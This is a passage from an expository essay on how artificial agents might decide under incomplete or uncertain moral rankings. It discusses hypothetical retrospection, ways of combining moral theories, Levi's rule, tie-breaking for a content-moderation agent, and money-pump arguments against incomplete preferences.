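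The central question is whether the player must be indifferent to which side of the coin gives which item. Suppose A is an apple, B is an orange and a third item is poison. It should not matter which side gives the apple and which gives the poison, and the same is true of the orange and the poison. Francis and Gustafsson derive the same indifference for the apple and the orange, using transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which allows someone comparing two gambles to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome.

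Anyone who keeps all of these assumptions must accept their conclusion and give up Competitiveness. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and develops a further impossibility result, that no decision theory allowing incomplete preferences can satisfy a small set of plausible constraints.

Comparing prospects seems better for a machine that makes many such choices. Over 10,000 posts, each filter would censor about half and leave about half up, but R would also send 10,000 explanations.

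Expected values can rank two actions even when none of their outcomes are ranked against each other. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days' holiday with a gamble that gives an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first package against either of the others. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. This comparison needs an interval scale for each factor but no weights between them.

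### Hypothetical retrospection

Another approach is to judge a choice by whether it would be defensible in hindsight. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for doing this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free trip to Hawaii. A person who takes the apple has missed a good chance of something much better, while one who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing but can still defend the decision, because the chance was worth taking.

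The program compares every possible outcome of one action with every possible outcome of another. Outcome b₁ of action a₁ gives rise to an objection against outcome b₂ of action a₂ if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did b₂ violate a moral principle that b₁ did not?
- Was a₂ more likely than a₁ to violate that principle?

The second question prevents the program from condemning a good decision because of bad luck. For utilitarianism, the two questions are whether b₂ had lower utility and whether a₂ had lower expected utility. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that face no objection, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

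Kolker and colleagues tested this on an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has a record that all the other students borrowed a certain book. It can use their data to recommend the book, or ignore the book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it and a 5% chance that the other students will find out that the system used their data. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it.

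| What matters | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (1) | expected utility 0.54 | expected utility 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−1) | expected utility 0.49 | expected utility 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−5) | expected utility 0.29 | expected utility 0.30 | ignore |
| Passing (1) and a ban on misusing data | acceptability 0 | acceptability 0.3 | ignore |

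The program's first three choices match those of expected utility, and its choices always will if utility is the only principle. In that case, the action with the highest expected utility faces no objections, while any action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that faces an objection. The procedure still needs an interval scale when used this way.

With the ban, every outcome of recommending the book faces an objection. Ignoring the book faces one only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The stakes don't affect these totals, so the program would still ignore the book if the student's life depended on it and the probabilities were the same.

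Kolker and colleagues also let designers treat some outcomes as immeasurably better than others, which is a form of lexical priority. They acknowledge that the better outcome then takes priority however unlikely it is. A tiny chance of the Hawaiian holiday could outweigh a lifetime's supply of apples.

### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the procedure to sequences of actions. Besides its own measure of worth and its own ordering, each moral consideration in the model has three parts:

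- a function that assigns worth to each step from one state of the world to another
- a function that combines the worth of possible results with their probabilities
- a test of whether two estimates are close enough to count as the same, so that the program knows when to stop refining them

For utility, the combining function calculates an expected value. For an absolute ban on stealing, worth records only whether a plan breaks the ban, and any chance of theft counts as a violation. This approach needs no interval scale, but Kolker and colleagues had already cited Hansson's view that forbidding any chance of a violation is too restrictive.

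In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery or take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or 84% overall. If he steals the insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing has a higher expected utility (−5) than waiting (−8.4), but the ban on stealing favours waiting.

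If one theory has priority, it blocks objections from lower theories when they conflict with it. If the theories have equal priority, the program looks for the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is the total probability of outcomes that face an objection, counting an outcome once for each theory that objects to it. If Hal's only plans are to wait throughout or to steal at once, the total is 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so he should wait. Making death a thousand times worse would not change either total.

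The paper's formula differs slightly from this description because it counts every individual objection, so dividing one plan's outcomes more finely could make a rival plan look worse.

The experiment used a longer version of the story, with ten-minute steps, a risk of arrest and separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's. The planner first found the undominated plans and then compared them by hypothetical retrospection.

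| Theories and their priority | Selected plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla | steal and leave the most money | 0.147 |

The paper attributes the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 to compensation, but the last test also gives Carla's welfare a lower priority, so compensation may not explain all of it. The results show that the planner responds to the priorities, but not that its choices match people's judgements. Each test took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the paper recommends the method only for small problems because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially.

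### Uncertainty about moral principles

Baum and Slavkovik give a formula for combining evaluations when both the context and the right moral theory are uncertain:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here v(a, c) is the value that theory v gives to option a in context c, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the actual context and v the correct theory. The sum covers every combination of context and theory.

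Suppose the context is known and the agent considers two theories. One emphasises history and sets w at 1, so censoring the post (O1) scores 0 and leaving it up (O2) scores 1. The other emphasises dignity and sets w at 2, so O1 scores 1 and O2 scores 0. If the agent is 60% confident in the history theory, the weighted sum is 0.4 for O1 and 0.6 for O2.

But we could express each theory's scores in different units without changing the view they represent. If we multiply the dignity theory's scores by 10, O1 gets 4 and O2 still gets 0.6, which reverses the ranking. To use the formula, we therefore have to assume that a one-point difference means the same amount of moral value in every theory. Baum and Slavkovik give all the theories the same range of possible values, but this does not ensure that they share a unit. Rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 would not solve the problem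 either, because a theory on which the choice hardly matters would then count as much as one on which it matters a great deal.

Their formula also allows each theory to give an option a list of values instead of a single number. Each option then has a list of expected values, and ranking by dominance may leave some options unranked.

Theories that only label actions as permissible or forbidden are even harder to include. Kolker and colleagues report that Ecoffet and Lehman's system, in which moral theories vote on what to do, cannot easily compare such labels with utilitarian scores.

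In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose Borda scores for theories that only rank options. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its confidence in the theory and adds the results. This method requires no common unit of value across theories, but it ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

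With only O1 and O2 available, O2 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and O1 scores −0.2. We then add O3, which censors the post and blocks every other copy of the photograph. We assume that the history theory ranks the options O2, O1, O3, and the dignity theory ranks them O1, O3, O2.

| Option | History theory (60%) | Dignity theory (40%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: censor the post | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
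| O2: leave it up | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| O3: censor and block every copy | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

O1 now ranks first, although both theories rank O3 below it and neither theory's assessment of O1 and O2 has changed. With Baum and Slavkovik's formula, adding O3 could not reverse the order of O1 and O2, because each option's score is independent of the other options.

Some sensitivity of this kind is hard to avoid when theories provide only rankings. Baum and Slavkovik cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can simultaneously ignore irrelevant options, respect unanimous preferences, and prevent any single ranking from always deciding the result.

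MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest giving similar options smaller weights so that near-copies don't distort the result. If O1 and O3 each count as half an option, O1 scores 0.3 and O2 scores 0.2, so O1 still ranks first. Giving O1 a weight of 0.7 and O3 a weight of 0.3 would put O2 back in first place. How the designer divides the weight between similar options can therefore determine whether the agent censors the post.

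## Choosing from an incomplete ranking

After ranking its options, an agent still needs a rule for which ones it may choose. Baum and Slavkovik try two rules on the marks in the moderation table. The first permits an option only if at least two factors favour it. Leaving the "Napalm Girl" post up (O2) passes because it has a plus on f5 (public domain) and f6 (historical document), but censoring the post (O1) fails because it has only one plus. The second rejects any option with an unfavourable factor. Both options fail, because O1 has a minus on f6 and O2 has a minus on f3 (the photo of a naked child).

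Small changes to these rules give the other possible results.

| Rule | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| At least one favourable factor | O1 and O2 |
| At least two favourable factors | O2 |
| Veto for a minus on f3 only | O1 |
| Veto for any minus | none |

The marks are the same in every row, so what the agent may do depends only on the rule. The threshold of two, like a count of satisfied values, depends on how the designer divides up the factors. If f5 and f6 were merged, neither option would pass.

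### Why a ranking does not settle permission

A ranking shows which options are better than others, but not whether any of them is acceptable. Suppose a platform ranks three wordings of a reminder by politeness, and three ways of publishing a stranger's home address by how few people will see it. Each ranking has a top option, but all three reminders are probably fine, while all three ways of publishing the address are wrong.

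Maximising views permit only the best available options. They permit only the first of Gustafsson's three acts, which are worth 100, 99 and 0. Maximising requires no information beyond the ranking, but it leaves no room for doing more than duty requires. It also permits the most discreet way of publishing the address if every available option involves publishing it.

Satisficing views permit every option that is good enough. With a threshold of 90, the acts worth 100 and 99 are both permissible. Critics object that someone may then choose the act worth 99 even if the better act would require no extra sacrifice. Defenders can reply that people need not make large personal sacrifices for small moral gains. This reply is weaker for a machine, which usually has nothing of its own to sacrifice, although the better act may burden its owners and users.

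Baum and Slavkovik's rule requiring two favourable factors is a satisficing rule. A designer who has only a partial ranking can use a benchmark option as the threshold instead of a number, but must then decide how to treat options that are unranked against it. Suppose the benchmark is leaving the post up, and censoring it is unranked against that option. A rule that permits any option at least as good as the benchmark forbids censoring, while a rule that permits any option not worse than the benchmark allows it.

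On scalar views, options are only better or worse than one another, never permissible or forbidden. The act worth 99 is slightly worse than the best act and much better than the worst, and it has no further moral status. A machine built on this view would go from evaluation to decision without moral assessment. Its designers would still have to tell it how to choose, and an auditor could not check whether it had ever done anything forbidden.

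### Best, undominated and Levi-admissible options

A maximising rule that permits only best options may permit nothing when some pairs are unranked. For example, if the weight w on f3 can be anything from 1 to 2, neither O1 nor O2 is at least as good as the other, so neither is best. Sen instead proposes permitting every undominated option, which here means both.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which admits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible weighting. Benavoli and colleagues express both rules as choice functions, which take a set of options A and return the ones the agent may choose. Let ν(x) be the list of option x's scores under the admissible weightings, and νₖ(x) its score under weighting k. The undominated options are

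C(A) = {z ∈ A : there is no y ∈ A with ν(y) > ν(z)}

where ν(y) > ν(z) means that y dominates z. Levi's rule gives

C(A) = {z ∈ A : for some k, no y ∈ A has νₖ(y) > νₖ(z)}

Every option that Levi's rule admits is also undominated, unless it ties for first place with an option that dominates it.

Benavoli and colleagues note that both functions are path-independent:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B)

This means an agent can narrow down one batch of options, add the remaining ones to the next batch and get the same result as if it had compared all the options at once. That helps a planner that generates its options gradually.

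The two rules disagree about blurring the photograph. Blurring scored (4, 4) for dignity and historical memory, censoring scored (10, 0), and leaving the post up scored (0, 10). Suppose the weight p on dignity can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Blurring beats censoring when p is below 0.4 and beats leaving the post up when p is above 0.6, so neither option ranks above it, and the other rule allows it. Levi's rule excludes it because no weighted sum puts blurring first.

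The argument for excluding blurring is that another option is better whichever weighting is correct. Tossing a coin between censoring the post and leaving it up gives an expected score of 5 on each value, which beats blurring under every weighting. But the coin toss always ends with a score of 0 on one of the two values. Someone who wants to avoid that has a reason to blur the photograph, and a weighted sum leaves that reason out. A designer who still finds blurring sensible should therefore doubt the weighted sum before accepting Levi's rule.

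Levi's rule also depends on which weightings the designer includes between the extremes, even though these do not affect which pairs are ranked. Suppose blurring were worth (6, 6). It would be best for any p between 0.4 and 0.6, so Levi's rule would admit it if the agent used the whole range. If the agent used only two reward models, at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the rule would exclude blurring, because leaving the post up would beat it 7 to 6 under one model and censoring would beat it 7 to 6 under the other.

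### Settling what remains

O1 and O2 are both undominated, and Levi's rule admits both, so the agent needs another way to choose between them. Baum, Hermanns and Speith describe one in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. The agent first removes the impermissible options, then applies non-moral criteria to the rest, and finally picks at random among any that are still tied.

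One example is a hospital robot that can answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. If the request has high priority, the robot must answer it. If the request has low priority and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charging station, the robot must recharge. Otherwise both options are permissible, and the robot chooses the one that better serves its ordinary goals.

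A designer could also set a fixed default, have the agent ask a person, or have it defer the decision. Each method has different drawbacks when the agent must decide quickly or often.

| Method | Fast decisions | Frequent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random picking | no real delay | similar cases get different treatment |
| Non-moral criteria | little delay if the agent already calculates them | the same moral value can lose every time |
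| Fixed default | no real delay | the same value loses, and people can learn to exploit the default |
| Asking a person | often too slow | needs many reviewers |
| Deferring | events may settle the matter first | a growing backlog |

Non-moral criteria can consistently favor one moral value over another, even if the agent uses them only where morality leaves the choice open. Suppose leaving a post up takes slightly less computing time than censoring it. An agent that used efficiency to decide on 10,000 unranked posts would then leave them all up, deciding against dignity in every case.

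Random picking would censor about half of those posts. Two users who shared the same photograph could then get opposite decisions, and the platform could not give either of them a reason. The agent could instead toss a coin once for each type of post and apply the result to later cases, but this would turn the random choice into a fixed default.

Asking a person about 10,000 posts a day, at five minutes each, would take 833 hours a day and require more than 100 full-time reviewers. In a car, even a few seconds may be too long to wait, because at 50 km/h the car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a passenger might need to answer. Wang thinks that handing control to a person would probably also defeat the purpose of automation in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems, and recommends concentrating on hard choices where agents decide less often or less quickly.

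Deferring can be worthwhile when it produces information. In Benavoli and colleagues' example of an online retailer, a customer asks for a refund on a product that may be defective. The company can pay at once, refuse, or have the product sent back for inspection, which costs €2 in shipping. In content moderation, however, waiting puts one of the options into effect. If the post stays online for two days while reviewers discuss it, the platform has chosen O2 for those two days, when most of the post's readers may see it.

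The agent could reduce these drawbacks by picking at random when the possible loss is small and sending the other cases to people. With w between 1 and 2, picking the wrong option loses at most 1 point under any admissible weighting. For another post, the possible loss might be only 0.1. This approach requires scores on an interval scale, because an agent that ranks only by dominance cannot measure the possible loss.

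### When every option is forbidden

If any minus vetoes an option, the moderation agent has nothing left to choose from. Baum, Hermanns and Speith call this a true moral dilemma. If designers want a system that never stops operating, they must choose top-ranked principles that always leave at least one option that all of them permit. Baum, Hermanns and Speith leave open what the system should do when there is no such option.

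They do mention a looser filter, which permits every option that at least one of the top-ranked principles permits. If one principle ranks censoring first and another ranks leaving the post up first, this filter permits both options instead of neither. It still excludes blurring if both principles rank it second.

If the moderation agent does nothing, the post stays online, which is O2, so stopping doesn't avoid the choice. Baum and Slavkovik's fallback of choosing the least objectionable option doesn't decide between O1 and O2 if they are unranked. The designer could have the agent set vetoes aside in order of importance, but this requires a priority order for the factors. If the agent set aside the veto for f6 first, it would censor the post.

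The agent could also look for another option before it breaks a rule. If the designer marks blurring as neutral on all three factors, no veto applies and blurring becomes the only permissible option. The veto rule would then select the compromise that Levi's rule excludes at (4, 4), because the veto rule checks only for harm. It would even accept an option that achieved nothing for either value.

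When an agent chooses a forbidden option, it should still record the option as forbidden. With the looser filter, the agent would record censoring the post as permissible, whereas with a fallback it would record a violation that it could not avoid. Designers can learn from a recorded violation that their rules conflict, and the platform has a reason to explain itself to the person who posted the photograph.

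### The money-pump objection

An agent that chooses any undominated option can go wrong over a series of choices. Let A be censoring the post, A+ censoring it and sending the poster an explanation, and B leaving it up. As in the small-improvement test, A+ ranks above A, but B is not ranked against either.

Suppose the agent has already done A+. At the first review it may switch to B, because B is not worse than A+. At the second it may switch to A, because A is not worse than B. The post is then censored without an explanation, which is worse than A+. If the agent picked at random at each review, this would happen to about 2,500 of 10,000 posts.

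Philosophers call this kind of series a money pump, because an agent in it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Here the agent loses an explanation rather than money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He calls this one "non-forcing", because the agent may also stop at B, so nobody could count on exploiting it. The platform still has reason to avoid it, since the explanations are lost whether or not anyone profits.

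### Refusing options worse than earlier ones

The obvious reply is that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has given up or turned down. At the second review, it would remember A+, so it would refuse A and keep B.

The rule does not make the agent refuse improvements. Suppose a new option C is better than what the agent now has. If some option it gave up were better than C, then by transitivity that option would also be better than what the agent now has, and the agent would already have broken the rule.

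Gustafsson objects that A+ is irrelevant by the second review because the agent can no longer get it. He assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. A should therefore be just as acceptable as it would be to an agent that had never had A+.

Gustafsson therefore thinks the mistake is the switch from A+ to B. Switching might lead to A, which is worse than A+, and it cannot lead to anything better than A+. He argues that a rational agent rejects a course of action that could turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. An agent that follows this principle keeps A+, so it avoids the pump by foresight, without any memory.

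But the precaution principle exposes the agent to another money pump. Let A− be slightly worse than A, and B− slightly worse than B, and suppose that no version of A is ranked against any version of B. The agent starts with A+ and knows that it will get up to four offers.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | offer 2 |
| 2 | A− | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
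| 4 | B− | the agent keeps A+ |

The agent works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, it could choose either B− or A+, because they are unranked.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. The agent would accept B.
- At offer 2, it could choose either A− now or B at the next offer, because they are unranked.
- At offer 1, refusing might therefore lead to A−, which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything better than A. The agent accepts A.

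The agent has given up A+ for A, although it could have kept A+ by refusing every offer. This pump is "forcing" because the agent's principles require it to accept the first offer.

The memory rule also blocks this pump. An agent that turned down B at offer 3 would refuse B− at offer 4, and one that turned down A at offer 1 would refuse A− at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 could then lead only to B or A+, neither of which is worse than A, so the agent no longer has a reason to accept A.

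The dispute is therefore about whether the agent may take its past into account. Gustafsson recognises that his argument for precaution would fail if an agent were rationally required to follow its own tie-breaking rule, but that requirement contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

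Separability seems less compelling for unranked pairs than for ranked ones. If A and B are unranked, an agent that refuses A and keeps B is not acting against its ranking. If it may choose between them by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why it may not choose by consulting its records.

Gustafsson's conclusion is also about rationality, whereas designers have to ask what effects a rule will have. He draws a similar distinction when he says that his argument against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects. A designer can agree with him that A+ is a sunk cost and still build the memory rule into the agent so that more people get explanations.

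The rule has practical drawbacks. If one program handles the first review and another handles appeals, they need a shared record, or the second may switch to A. The agent also has to update its comparisons when circumstances change. For example, if explanations turn out to help people evade moderation, A+ may no longer be better than A, and the agent should not refuse A because of an outdated ranking.

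### Planning ahead

Memory alone does not prevent an agent from missing improvements. Suppose it starts with A and can switch to A+ only if it first switches to B. It may refuse B, because A and B are unranked. It then stays with A although it could have had A+. It hasn't broken the memory rule, because A is not worse than B and the agent has never turned down A+.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which combines memory with planning. Roughly, an agent with a transitive ranking considers all the plans it could still carry out and keeps those with undominated results. It then picks one that was not worse than any other such plan at an earlier stage.

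In the example, the possible results are A, B and A+, so the agent rejects the plan of staying with A. If it starts with A+ and can switch to B and then to A, it rejects the plan that ends in A.

Petersen proves that when the outcome of each plan is certain, an agent that follows this rule and reconsiders its plans at every step never ends up with something worse than another available plan would have given it. He proves similar results for agents that predict their own later choices by working backwards, and for many cases with uncertain outcomes. Agents that work backwards can lose this protection if their version of the rule omits the condition about earlier stages.

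The agent can plan this way only if it knows which choices lie ahead. A moderation agent that doesn't know B leads to A+ may stay with A. An agent that definitely ranked A above B would make the same mistake, so the problem isn't specific to incomplete rankings.

### Does the rule complete the ranking?

An agent with such a rule may still come to act as if its ranking were complete. After switching from A+ to B, it always refuses A, so an observer might conclude that it ranks B above A. Petersen calls this the "trammelling" concern. It matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to make AI agents willing to shut down, because the proposal relies on the agents leaving some options unranked.

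Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. It could just as easily have picked the water when it set out.

The reply is less straightforward when the agent meets options it had never considered, because it could not have included them in its original plan. For some of these cases, Petersen proves that the agent's past choices can settle only a limited number of unranked pairs, and that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it makes.

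A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. This is true of the moderation agent within a single post. Its decisions about that post would fit a complete ranking, but it could pick a different plan for the next post, and over a thousand posts an observer would see it choose both ways. The objection is more serious for an agent that makes a single plan for everything it will ever do, because its first arbitrary choice would settle all the later ones.
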